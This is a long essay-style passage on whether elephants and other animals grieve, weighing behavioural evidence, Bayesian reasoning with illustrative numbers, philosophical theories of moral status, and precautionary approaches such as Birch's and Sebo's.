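An elephant may suffer from a companion's absence without understanding that the companion is dead. This could still be grief, since people also grieve when someone goes missing or enters a persistent vegetative state, as Millar notes. If the companion never returns and the elephant's distress becomes a lasting response to losing that particular companion, it is reasonable to call it grief. Grieving a death also requires the survivor to understand that the companion's state is permanent.

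Brooks Pribac (2015), in *Animal Grief*, argues that emphasizing higher cognitive processes leads researchers to underrate separation distress. The warning is useful because an animal that cannot understand that its companion is gone for good might suffer more, since it has no reason to stop searching.

The death of an elderly chimpanzee named Pansy at a Scottish safari park in 2008 shows how difficult it is to tell feeling from instinct. Cameras recorded three other chimpanzees grooming her, watching her face as her breathing stopped and gently shaking her. Keepers removed the body the next day. For weeks the survivors were subdued and ate less, which could have been a response to her absence. But for a week they also avoided the platform where she had died, which her absence alone does not obviously explain. The death itself seems to have mattered to them, though they may have avoided the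 platform because they associated it with danger, as the scrub jays did with places where they found a body.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain what it does. This rule became known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. He had watched it learn to do this by putting its head through the railings in various places until it happened to lift the latch. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

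The canon is useful for reports of elephant burials. It is fairly likely that elephants brought at least some of the dead calves found in ditches in northern Bengal to those ditches. Post-mortem findings count against the calves having fallen in, because they indicated that the calves had been in poor health and died of natural causes. According to Nautilus, bruises suggested that elephants had carried them a long way by the legs and trunk, and a camera trap photographed an elephant dragging a calf across a plantation.

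The elephants may have buried the calves by accident. They may have lost their grip on a body while crossing a ditch and knocked soil onto it as they tried to get it back. This explanation requires only attachment to the calf and some clumsiness, so under Morgan's canon researchers should prefer it until someone sees elephants cover a body on purpose.

The canon is a better argument against crediting elephants with a concept of death than against crediting them with distress. Morgan's ranking runs from simple learning up to reasoning, and it is not clear that feeling ranks high on it. Pain, for example, does not require much intelligence. An elephant that feels miserable without understanding why may have a simpler mind than one that calmly classifies a body as permanently inactive.

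Researchers can also misjudge which explanation is simpler. Nautilus reports that some scientists thought the default explanation for the orca Tahlequah's behaviour should be that she did not realise her calf was dead and hoped it would revive. But hope is a fairly sophisticated state, and it isn't obvious that hoping requires less mental ability than grieving.

The canon also doesn't justify concluding that a higher process is absent. If curiosity is enough to explain why Sage sniffed Eleanor's remains, her sniffing gives us little reason to believe either that she was grieving or that she wasn't. Morgan later added that researchers may appeal to a higher process if they have independent evidence that the animal is capable of it.

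### De Waal's charge of anthropodenial

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists worried too much about anthropomorphism, the mistake of attributing to animals human qualities they lack. He called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", which is rejecting in advance the possibility that humans and animals share a quality. If two closely related species behave similarly in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. Otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour twice in different ways.

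De Waal's argument is strongest for chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only several million years ago. Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor around 100 million years ago, a small mammal that probably lived nothing like an elephant. If it did not guard its dead, elephants and humans developed the behaviour separately, perhaps with different mechanisms. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that elephants share our separation distress, which probably evolved much earlier, than to the claim that they share our response to corpses.

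His charge of anthropodenial also applies to some critics more than others. It fits those who say that elephants cannot grieve because grief is human, but critics who say that the collar records of three elephants are too few to establish grief are only asking for better data. Gonçalves similarly defends his colleagues, saying that they are studying a difficult subject rigorously. Brandon Keim, who wrote the Nautilus article, still asks why researchers should begin by assuming that animals do not understand death, rather than that they might.

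Keim has a point, because no default assumption is neutral. While the evidence is weak, researchers who start by assuming that elephants grieve can keep that view for a long time, and so can those who start by assuming that they don't. Researchers would do better to state how likely it seemed beforehand that elephants feel loss, and how much each finding should change that estimate.

### A worked example of weighing the evidence

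Suppose an elephant dies and we want to know whether her closest companion feels the loss. All the numbers here are invented. We start with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of felt loss, or a probability of 20%. To update the odds, we multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if the companion feels the loss divided by its probability if she doesn't.

| Finding | Probability if she feels the loss | Probability if she doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of felt loss |
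|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers touch the body | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
| She eats less for six weeks, but distant companions don't | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 51% |
| Her stress hormones rise over the same weeks, but theirs don't | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 76% |

Touching by strangers hardly changes the estimate, because strangers would probably investigate a body whether or not a close companion was grieving. The change in eating matters much more, because it lasts and depends on the relationship. Its ratio of 4 is right only if the study has dealt with other explanations. If the survivor were an unweaned calf, it would probably do badly without its mother's milk whatever it felt. The second probability might then be 0.50 instead of 0.15, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

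The final figure of 76% is too high, because it treats the hormone result as independent of the change in eating. An elephant that eats less is short of energy, which can raise her stress hormones whether or not she is sad. Suppose that, among elephants that are eating less, hormones rise in 75% of those that feel a loss and 60% of those that don't. The hormone result then has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 1.25. This lowers the final probability to 57%, so most of the apparent support from the hormones came from counting the eating result twice.

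A large collection of similar cases can mislead in the same way. If we treated 25 videos of elephants touching the bodies of strangers as independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.06, they would multiply the odds by about 4 and raise the probability from 20% to 51%. But once we know that elephants generally touch carcasses, another video of one doing so adds almost no evidence about grief.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. The corrected calculation would give 84% with even odds and 21% with odds of 1 to 20. Panksepp and LeDoux could therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about whether this elephant was probably grieving, because they disagree about how readily mammalian brains produce feelings.

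### Elephants may be sentient without grieving

Grief requires much more than sentience, but people who doubt that elephants grieve can easily come to doubt that they feel anything. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose we are 95% sure that elephants are sentient and think that, if they are, there is a 60% chance that this survivor feels the loss. The probability of felt loss is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Now suppose a new study shows that the survivor ate less because of a tooth abscess, and the 60% falls to 20%, which lowers the probability of felt loss to 19%. Our confidence that elephants are sentient should hardly change, and an elephant with a tooth abscess is probably in pain.

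An elephant may also feel something beside a body without feeling loss. She might be frightened by the smell of lions, excited by the gathering or curious about a strange object. Emotional arousal beside a carcass is therefore more direct evidence of sentience than of grief. George Wittemyer told San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance that the behaviour he had watched was something researchers "cannot fully comprehend". This is compatible with his confidence that elephants feel deeply, because it can be much easier to tell that an animal feels something than what it feels.

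### Observations that would favour each explanation

Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Grieving* summarises an article whose author thinks that animals "grieve because they have loved", but that nobody understands grief well enough to predict when it will occur. This makes the idea hard to test. If researchers count a dramatic response as grief and a calm one as hidden grief, no observation can count against the idea. They should therefore decide in advance what the feeling and instinct explanations each predict.

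| Explanation | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Elephants are learning about danger | They gather more after violent deaths than after deaths from old age, and avoid the place afterwards. |
| Elephants are learning who has died | Rivals investigate as keenly as friends, and interest falls sharply once they have identified the body. |
| Elephants are trying to care for a helpless companion | They lift and guard sedated elephants in the same way, and stop once the body has clearly changed. |
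| Survivors suffer a companion's absence | Close companions show a similar lasting change when an elephant leaves alive. |
| Survivors grieve a death | Close companions that examined the body stop searching sooner than those that did not, but remain withdrawn. |

More than one explanation could be correct. Elephants might come to a body to find out who has died, and one of them might then be distressed to find her sister.

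None of these observations would directly show whether a response is felt, but a test of mood might help. Researchers teach an animal that one sound means food and another means no food, then play a sound halfway between them. Rats living in unpredictable conditions are less likely to respond to the ambiguous sound as if food were coming, much as unhappy people tend to expect the worst. Zoo elephants could learn this task during their normal training, before any of them died. If close companions of a dead elephant became more pessimistic for several weeks and other herd members did not, curiosity about the body would not easily explain the change. LeDoux could still object that an animal might make pessimistic judgements unconsciously. But a general change in mood is more likely if the survivor feels bad than if she doesn't, so the result should raise the probability that she feels the loss.

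## Whether an animal without an inner life can be a moral patient

Suppose Tonie, the elephant Joyce Poole found beside a dead newborn calf, had felt nothing. She would still have driven off the vultures and drunk ninety litres of water, but without feeling loss or thirst. Real elephants are very unlikely to be like this. Feelings normally come together with wants, needs and a life to lose, so philosophers use such cases to ask which of these makes a being a moral patient.

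### Singer's argument that only feeling beings have interests

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the important question about animals was "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they could reason or talk. Singer (1989) built on this in *All Animals Are Equal*, arguing that we should give equal consideration to every being's similar interests, whatever its species. He calls the capacity to suffer or enjoy things "a prerequisite for having interests at all". A stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road by a schoolboy, because nothing he does could matter to it, but a mouse does, because it would suffer.

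*Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* explains why Singer chose sentience over intelligence. People differ greatly in intelligence, so intelligence can't be the reason they all deserve equal consideration. Nearly everyone can suffer, but so can many animals, and Singer accepts that these animals deserve equal consideration too.

The stone is a poor test of whether feeling is necessary for having interests, because it also isn't alive and has no needs or wants. An elephant that searched for water but felt nothing would be a better test, and it is less obvious that she would have no interests.

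The answer depends partly on what interests are. De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain that on one theory, something is in someone's interests if it gives them more pleasure or less pain, and on another, if it satisfies their desires. On the second theory, they don't have to feel the satisfaction or even know about it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, wanting her to recover, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, his desire is satisfied, although he never finds out. Parfit doubted that her recovery would make his life go better. But anyone who accepts the desire theory needs a further argument to exclude an unfeeling elephant that wants water, whereas the pleasure theory already excludes her because she feels neither pleasure nor pain.

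The philosopher David Chalmers tests how much an inner life matters by imagining "zombies", which are as much like humans as possible but have no inner life. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he would save one ordinary human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies, which suggests that an inner life matters a great deal. He is much less sure whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, though the choice should be easy if zombies didn't matter at all.

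### Regan's subjects of a life

Tom Regan also defended animals, but he thought Singer valued the wrong thing. Regan argued that if only pleasure and pain count, an individual is like a cup that has no value apart from the liquid in it. He thought individuals themselves had value.

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan begins with people who cannot reason about morality or have duties, such as some people with severe mental disabilities. It would still be wrong to use them as mere resources, and he suggests this is because each is the "subject of a life" that can go well or badly for the one living it. Such a subject has perceptions, beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of the future and an emotional life that includes pleasure and pain. Many animals meet this description, and Regan was confident that normal mammals at least a year old do.

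An unfeeling elephant would not meet Regan's criterion for moral status, because she would have no emotional life. However, Regan presented the criterion as enough for moral status, not as the only way to have it. His argument gives us no reason to count her as a moral patient, but it doesn't rule her out either.

### Kant's indirect duties and Korsgaard's revision

Immanuel Kant thought we owe duties only to rational beings, which can ask whether they ought to act on an inclination and hold themselves to a moral law. Animals can't do this, so Kant treated them as means to human ends and opposed cruelty to them only because it could make people treat each other worse. In his lectures on ethics, he says that a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog.

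This view gives an unfeeling elephant almost as much protection as one that feels. If the unfeeling elephant screamed and trembled when beaten, the person beating her would probably become more callous, particularly if he didn't know that she felt nothing. But he would not owe it to her to refrain, so she would not be a moral patient.

The main weakness of Kant's account is that it makes the wrongness of cruelty to animals depend on how it affects the cruel person. If a man could torture dogs and remain perfectly kind to people, Kant would have trouble explaining why the torture was wrong. Most of us think it is wrong because of what it does to the dogs.

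In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard tries to correct this from within Kant's philosophy. She argues that when I choose to eat, rest or escape pain, I treat the fact that something is good for me as a reason to pursue it, and expect others to respect that reason. But food and relief from pain are good for me because I am an animal, not because I am rational. So I am already committed to thinking that what is good for an animal matters, and consistency requires me to extend this to other animals. Our moral laws can therefore protect animals that can't make such laws themselves.

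A stricter Kantian could reply that a person's comfort matters only because a rational being has chosen it. Korsgaard's view seems more convincing, since we relieve a baby's pain without waiting for the baby to choose anything.

Her argument does not extend to beings that feel nothing. She distinguishes a functional good, which is whatever keeps something working properly, from the good of a creature that experiences its own condition as welcome or unwelcome. Oil is good for an engine only in the functional sense, and water would be good for an unfeeling elephant in the same way.

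### How Carruthers changed his mind

Peter Carruthers has defended three different positions on animals that may lack an inner life. *Brute Experience* (1989) begins with a driver who is deep in thought on a familiar road. He steers around a parked lorry, so he must see it, but he is not aware of seeing it. Carruthers argues that an experience is conscious only if it is available to conscious thought, and that a conscious thought must itself be available for further thought. He considers it obvious that dogs, pigs and chickens don't think about their thoughts. All their experiences, including pain, would therefore be nonconscious, like the driver's experience of the lorry.

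Carruthers then imagined Mary, who shows normal pain behaviour when someone injures her legs but sincerely says she feels nothing. He argued that if she and several others were hurt in an accident, a doctor who knew about her condition should treat the others first, even if she screamed loudest. He concluded that animals' pains likewise make no moral claim on us. He thought the same theory applied to babies' pains, but wanted people to keep sympathising with babies because of the effect on the adults they will become.

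In a note in a later reprint of the article, Carruthers withdraws both the theory of consciousness and the conclusion about sympathy. He had come to think that Mary was a misleading example. Her calm reports come from the conscious part of her mind, which has no access to the pain or to any desire to be rid of it. If she has such a desire, she is no better placed than anyone else to say that frustrating it doesn't harm her.

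Carruthers argued in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) that the most basic psychological harm is a frustrated desire. Patients given certain kinds of morphine report that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, which suggests that pain is normally bad because we want it to stop. In his sense, a desire is frustrated when an animal wants something and believes that it isn't getting it. A thirsty animal can want to drink and register that it is not drinking without thinking about its own desire.

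To show that the frustration doesn't have to feel like anything, Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb. Phenumb sees, hears and talks like anyone else, but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. If he has struggled for years towards a goal and asks for help, it seems right to help him, even though success won't make him feel better. Carruthers concludes that sympathy can be appropriate for someone whose desires are frustrated even if he doesn't feel frustrated, and so for animals even if they have no conscious experiences.

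The step from Phenumb to animals is the weakest part of the argument. Phenumb has a rich inner life, and this may be why we sympathise with him. Carruthers replies that Phenumb differs from an animal only in having beliefs and preferences about his own desires, and that these are not what we sympathise with. But this assumes that consciousness is nothing more than the availability of mental states to such higher-order thoughts. Anyone who rejects that theory can say that Phenumb has something important that an unfeeling animal lacks.

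Carruthers (2004), in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, extends the argument to grief. An animal knows that its mate or infant is dead or lost, and this knowledge changes its body, for example by making it sluggish. The animal perceives the change and strongly wants it to stop. Carruthers thinks all this could happen without an inner life. He calls it grief, but in this report's terms it would be a grief-like response. He excludes plants, because a withered plant has no mental life that the damage could affect. He claims only that sympathy for such animals is appropriate, and treats whether we owe it to them as a question for moral theory.

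By 2019 Carruthers had adopted the global workspace theory, on which information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory, reasoning and speech. Animals have some of these systems but not the full human set. Carruthers concludes in *Human and Animal Minds*, according to Simon's review of the same title, that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

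In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers compares this to choosing a neighborhood. Someone moving to a city visits an area and says, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!", but she can't list what makes it so. Asking whether another area is of that sort means asking whether she would make the same judgement there. Similarly, we pick out consciousness by attending to our own experience and thinking "this". Asking whether a monkey has states like this means asking what the monkey would judge if it had our tendencies to judge. But a monkey that could make such judgements would have a much more human mind, so we could learn nothing about real monkeys from its answer. Carruthers accepts that the same is true of human infants.

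If Carruthers is right, "elephants feel nothing" is neither true nor false. Simon reports that Carruthers thinks this need not change how we treat animals, since we can sympathise with their wants and needs instead. But his book does not refute people who think that only felt pain is bad. They would have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad.

There are good reasons to doubt Carruthers's conclusion. He assumes that consciousness is not a special property over and above what the brain does. Simon points out that even if this is true, a word can refer to a natural kind that its users know little about. "Consciousness" might refer to a particular brain process, in which case the question of which animals have it could have an answer even if we don't know it. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020) adds that it may be a definite fact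 that many animals share a core broadcasting mechanism with us.

In *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, Barcellos (2025) argues that Carruthers contradicts himself. According to Barcellos, Carruthers treats consciousness as all-or-nothing, like being square, rather than as having borderline cases, like being bald. This seems hard to reconcile with Carruthers's claim that there is no fact about whether infants are conscious.

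### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer argues that feeling probably has no special moral importance, even in people. He starts from the assumption that the mind consists entirely of physical processes. But when we attend to our own pain, it doesn't seem to be a physical process. So either felt pain doesn't exist, in which case it can't give anyone moral status, or it exists but is quite different from how it seems.

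Kammerer has two arguments about the second possibility. The first resembles Carruthers's. Whatever process turns out to be pain in humans, other species will have processes that are similar in some ways and different in others. In some cases, whether to call these processes conscious will only be a decision about how to use a word, and an animal's moral status shouldn't depend on that.

The second argument concerns our reasons for thinking that felt pain is bad, which we seem to know with unusual certainty just by paying attention to the pain. If this attention misleads us about what pain is, we should rely on it less when judging pain's value. Kammerer compares this to learning that God is just the whole of nature. People who obeyed God because they believed he was perfectly good would no longer have that reason to obey.

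Someone could reply that we can be wrong about what a thing is but right about its value. People knew that water was good for thirst long before they knew any chemistry. Kammerer anticipates this kind of reply and says its defenders would have to explain why introspection should be reliable about value in particular. The demand is fair, but the badness of agony still seems at least as certain as his theory of the mind. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer continues the dispute with Leonard Dung, who defends the importance of sentience.

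Kammerer proposes basing ethics on desires instead of sentience, because desires can be defined by what they do. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. He doesn't expect a sharp line between beings that matter and beings that don't. Some researchers think even bacteria value certain conditions in a very basic way. At the other extreme, a person may want something to flourish and also want to go on wanting this, which comes close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called caring. Kammerer thinks frustrating this kind of caring matters more than frustrating a basic desire.

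This proposal has a practical advantage. Neil Levy, commenting on the ethics of invertebrates, notes that there is less doubt that animals have certain mental states than that they are conscious. For example, researchers can measure how hard an elephant will work for water.

However, desires raise some of the same problems as feelings. Whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar wants the sugar looks like another decision about how to define a word. We may also think frustrated desires matter largely because we know how frustration feels. Kammerer accepts that we can't simply carry over our old reasons for caring about animal pain, so he rejects Carruthers's view that everything can stay much as it was.

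### Goodpaster and Taylor on being alive

Some environmental philosophers think a being can be a moral patient without feelings or desires. *Da considerabilidade moral dos seres vivos* ("On the moral considerability of living beings") (Felipe, 2006) discusses Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 argument that life is the right criterion. Pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals stay alive. Goodpaster found it odd to care about them but not about life itself, since plants also have needs that we can meet or neglect.

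This argument is too quick, because the reason a capacity evolved may not be what matters about it. Sexual pleasure presumably evolved because it leads to offspring, but it doesn't follow that offspring are what matters whenever people enjoy sex.

Paul Taylor gave a fuller argument in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities all tend towards its own survival, growth and reproduction. We can therefore say what is good for a tree without asking whether the tree cares. Taylor recognised that this doesn't prove we owe the tree anything, but he thought we would respect it if we saw humans as one species among many, with no claim to be superior. On his account, an unfeeling elephant would deserve the same respect, since she would be as alive as any other elephant.

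Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* objects that a result can be good without being good for the thing involved. Repairing a table may be good, but the table doesn't benefit. Taylor could reply that a table, unlike a tree, does nothing to maintain itself. A harder objection is that bacteria are alive too, so washing our hands would be a moral problem. Goodpaster separated whether a being counts from how much it counts, and Taylor allowed people to defend themselves against harmful organisms. But if other claims always outweigh those of bacteria, calling bacteria moral patients makes little practical difference.

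### A Vulcan, a plant and a thermostat

Chalmers thinks an inner life is probably necessary for moral status, but pleasure and pain are not. He imagines "Vulcans", named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. In the terms used here, they have an inner life but are not sentient. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

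Chalmers supports this judgement by imagining people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If these people matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why a being with no pleasures or pains should matter so much less. If they matter only slightly, real people with a narrow emotional range should also matter less than others, which he finds obviously false.

The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that without pleasure or pain, Vulcans would have no good reasons to do anything. He compares them to the man in Warren Quinn's example who turns on every radio he sees, for no purpose and without enjoying it. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan is different because she judges that science is important. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and think that each can occur without the other.

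The Vulcan case is good evidence that a thinking being can matter without feeling pleasure or pain, but weaker evidence about elephants. An elephant presumably doesn't judge that reaching water is a worthwhile project. If she saw and heard but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant, she would be more like Quinn's man, who has urges but no reasons, than like a Vulcan. Smithies also imagines a blob on the sea floor that sometimes experiences brightness and nothing else. Chalmers is unsure whether the blob would have even partial moral status. Luke Roelofs proposes a position between these cases, giving moral status to any being whose conscious states motivate it, which would include our elephant if her urges were conscious.

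The difference between being conscious and feeling pleasure or pain may not matter much for animals in practice. Chalmers thinks pleasure and pain are probably among the oldest kinds of conscious experience, so most or all conscious animals are likely to have them. The Vulcan is conscious, so the thought experiment doesn't directly address animals with no inner life. Chalmers thinks unfelt desires might matter morally, but he is less confident than Carruthers that they do.

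A thermostat is a problem for anyone who bases moral status on goals. It detects that a room is too cold and turns on the heat, so in a loose sense it has a goal, yet nobody thinks we wrong it by opening a window. Carruthers can exclude it because it has no beliefs and doesn't reason about what to do. An elephant that remembers a distant waterhole and finds another route when a fence blocks the way is very different from a thermostat, while a plant that grows towards the light is closer to one. Taylor counts the plant as a moral patient but excludes the thermostat, because the thermostat's goal comes from the people who made it.

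The table shows whether each philosopher would count four kinds of being as moral patients.

| Philosopher | Elephant that feels nothing | Vulcan | Plant | Elephant that feels but does not reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regan | Left open | Left open | Left open | Probably |
| Kant | No | Yes, because it is rational | No | No |
| Korsgaard | No | Yes, because it is rational | No | Yes |
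| Carruthers (1999 and 2004) | Sympathy is appropriate, duty left open | Probably | No | Sympathy is appropriate, duty left open |
| Kammerer | Yes, if it has desires | Yes | Slightly, if at all | Yes |
| Goodpaster and Taylor | Yes | Yes, if it is alive | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

### Animals that feel but do not reflect

Most of these philosophers would consider an elephant a moral patient if it felt pain, even if it never thought about that pain. Singer requires only that the elephant can suffer, and Korsgaard requires only that things can be good or bad for it. Regan requires more, including memory and some sense of the future, but an elephant that remembers companions and distant water sources probably qualifies.

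Kant is the main exception. Scruton (1996), in *Animal rights and wrongs*, also complains that philosophers who focus on suffering overlook the difference between moral beings and the rest of nature. That difference is real, since we can blame a poacher but not a lion. But it concerns who has duties, and we also owe things to beings that have no duties, such as babies.

Carruthers's early argument was more radical, because he denied that there could be feeling without the capacity for reflection. If he had been right and elephants couldn't think about their own thoughts, they would feel nothing. This would rescue the argument that elephants have no real inner life because they cannot contemplate death.

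But Carruthers's theory is much less certain than the feelings it would rule out. A person in agony often can't think about anything, yet the agony is no milder. Carruthers could reply that the pain was still available to be thought about. A newborn baby lacks even the capacity to think about its pain, and it is far easier to believe that the theory is wrong than that a screaming baby feels no pain.

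### What grief would add

On none of these views does an animal need to grieve to be a moral patient. Grief matters for other reasons.

If an elephant can miss one particular companion, people have a further way to harm her. They can replace food they take from her, but no other elephant can fully replace that companion. People could therefore cause her serious and lasting suffering without touching her or taking anything she needs to survive. If Kammerer is right, she could be harmed without feeling it, because she would have a strong desire that nobody could satisfy.

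If elephants grieve, killing one also wrongs the survivors. A poacher who shot Eleanor would have wronged Maya too, if Maya grieved. But the survivors' grief can't be the main reason killing is wrong. If it were, shooting an entire family would be better than shooting one member, because nobody would be left to grieve. The main wrong must be to the elephants that die, just as murdering a hermit whom nobody will miss wrongs the hermit.

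Whether grief would raise an elephant's moral status is much less clear. On Singer's view, grief would give her more interests, but her pain would count the same as equally intense pain in an animal that never grieved. Regan thought all subjects of a life had equal value, so grief could help show that an elephant is a subject of a life, but could not give her more value than any other. Kammerer's scale leaves more room for degrees of moral status. Wanting one particular companion back seems more sophisticated than wanting food, although a caring person also wants to go on having this desire, and an elephant may not.

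Chalmers is attracted to the idea that conscious thought gives a being full moral status, equal to a human's. On this view, a grieving elephant that consciously thought about her absent companion might have full status. He recognises that evidence of conscious thought in animals would challenge this idea, and that full status might require further conditions. Grief need not involve much thought, so finding grief in an elephant would not settle whether she has full moral status.

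Even if elephants have a higher moral status, that doesn't settle exactly how we should treat them. *Theories of Moral Considerability* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) points out that knowing animals deserve moral consideration isn't enough to determine whether eating them is wrong. We also need to know whether they have rights and how to weigh their interests against others.

### The objection that mourning favours animals like us

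People are moved by elephants that stand over their dead because human mourners do much the same. If we count mourning toward an animal's moral status, we may be favoring animals for resembling us. An octopus lives mostly alone, and the female usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. She has little opportunity to mourn, but we can't infer from this whether losing an arm hurts her.

The objection is right about what to infer from an absence of mourning. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that complex behaviour evolved separately in several groups of animals with very different bodies and brains, and that we should not restrict sentience to mammals or vertebrates. If he is right, looking for human-like responses to death would be a poor way to find out which animals feel.

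We should still take grief into account where it exists. If an elephant grieves, separating her from a close companion hurts her in a way that it would not hurt an animal indifferent to company. We would be responding to that harm, not to her resemblance to us. An octopus can have strong interests that elephants lack, such as having a den to hide in, and we should take those just as seriously.

Even if everyone accepted this reply, a bias could remain towards animals whose distress people easily recognise. Photographs of mourning elephants attract sympathy and donations, while few people would recognise distress in a crab. Researchers could partly correct for this by looking for signs of suffering that suit each species, such as a crab tending a wound or giving up a good shelter to avoid an electric shock.

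## Decisions about elephants while the evidence is incomplete

When an elephant dies in a zoo, her keepers have a few hours to decide whether to leave the body with her companions. They can't wait for researchers to establish whether elephants grieve. Managers who move or cull elephants also have to decide without knowing whether the remaining animals will feel a loss.

### What the New York Declaration says about mammals

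In 2024 the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo tried to find out how far scientists agree about which animals are conscious. Andrews recalls in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that they worked out a statement with 39 scholars, including neuroscientists, philosophers and animal cognition researchers.

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) finds "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in non-human mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, including insects. Its signatories, including Andrews, Birch and Sebo, add that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

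Elephants are mammals, so they belong to the group with the strongest support for consciousness. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* points out that the Declaration does not call consciousness proven in any animal. The Declaration also concerns conscious experience in general and does not mention grief, so someone can accept all of it and still doubt that Maya missed Eleanor.

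The Declaration's *Background* page describes one of the experiments behind it, in which crows learned to report with head movements whether they had seen a stimulus. They usually answered correctly unless the stimulus was very dim. The researchers could check the answers because they knew when a stimulus was present. Nobody can check an elephant's feelings about a dead companion in this way, which is one reason the evidence of grief is weaker than the evidence of consciousness.

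Some critics think the Declaration claims too much. An opinion article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, calls it a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami thinks the Declaration is confused, and argues that its only coherent claim is that animals have sensations, which people have always known and which already demands a humane attitude. For elephants, Ben-Yami's view and the Declaration lead to much the same treatment. On either view, a keeper who finds an abscess should give the elephant pain relief, but it is much less clear what the keeper should do when the elephant's companion dies.

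### Birch's precautions

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) sets out a method for making decisions about animals whose sentience is uncertain. The first step is to ask whether an animal is a "sentience candidate". To qualify, an animal must be well enough studied that its sentience is a realistic possibility and that people can identify what might harm it and design precautions. Birch does not require proof, or even that sentience be more likely than not.

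The second step is to choose precautions that are proportionate to the risk. Birch considers a precaution proportionate if it is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar risks. Scientists can advise on the risks, but Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate, because how much people should give up to protect an animal is a question about values.

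Birch designed the method for animals whose sentience is in doubt, but it can be adapted to a particular kind of suffering. There seems to be a realistic possibility that elephants feel loss. They form long-lasting bonds, a close companion stayed near Eleanor much longer than two near strangers did, and they probably share the opioid system that affects separation calls in other animals. There is also enough evidence to suggest precautions, such as keeping close companions together. Whether a given precaution is proportionate depends on the burdens it would impose and whom it might help.

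### Sebo's argument from a non-negligible chance

Sebo argues that if there is a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient, we should give it some consideration when we decide how to treat it. We reason like this about other risks. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but it is still wrong to drive drunk, because the chance of killing someone is too high to ignore.

Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have used one in a thousand as an example of a chance large enough to count. This is a much lower bar than most people would set for a "realistic possibility". But Sebo's conclusion is modest, since giving an animal consideration only means taking its possible interests into account. A zoo could consider the chance that elephants want to see a body and still remove the body because of the risk of disease.

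The argument applies to elephant grief even if the evidence for it is weak. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that elephants feel loss still puts the probability far above the threshold of one in a thousand.

### Multiplying the harm by its probability

A third approach is to multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability. If an elephant has a 20% chance of suffering a loss that would reduce her welfare by 10 units, the expected harm is 2 units. We then choose the option with the lowest total expected harm.

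In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Sebo contrasts the expected-harm approach with a simple precautionary principle, on which we should treat a being as sentient whenever it might be. The precautionary principle gives an animal with a 5% chance of sentience the same protection as one with a 95% chance, while the expected-harm approach counts the second animal's suffering nineteen times as much. Birch's method falls between the two. All animals that pass his first step are candidates, but people can still consider the strength of the evidence when deciding what is proportionate.

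Multiplication makes options easy to compare and forces people to reveal their assumptions, but the numbers may mean very little. Nobody has measured a unit of grief, and one well-informed scientist could put the probability of felt loss at 10% while another put it at 80%. Birch's method avoids false precision, but two panels could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence and be unable to say exactly where they disagreed.

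The approaches also treat extreme harms differently. In a simple expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering is as bad as a certain 10 units. Someone who thinks we should take special care to avoid the worst outcomes has a reason to prefer precaution.

### Whether caution demands too much

A common objection is that people could hardly do anything if they had to guard against every possible kind of suffering. Farmers kill insects when they plough, so growing vegetables becomes a moral problem if insects might be sentient.

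Birch can reply that a precaution has to be proportionate. A farmer who would go hungry without ploughing does not have to stop, but might reasonably have to avoid a pesticide that kills slowly if a quicker one costs the same. Sebo accepts part of the objection and concludes in his 2018 article that morality is more demanding than many people realise. This is a fair answer, since people who profited from slavery also found its abolition demanding. But a principle that requires far more than anyone will do gives little guidance on what to do first.

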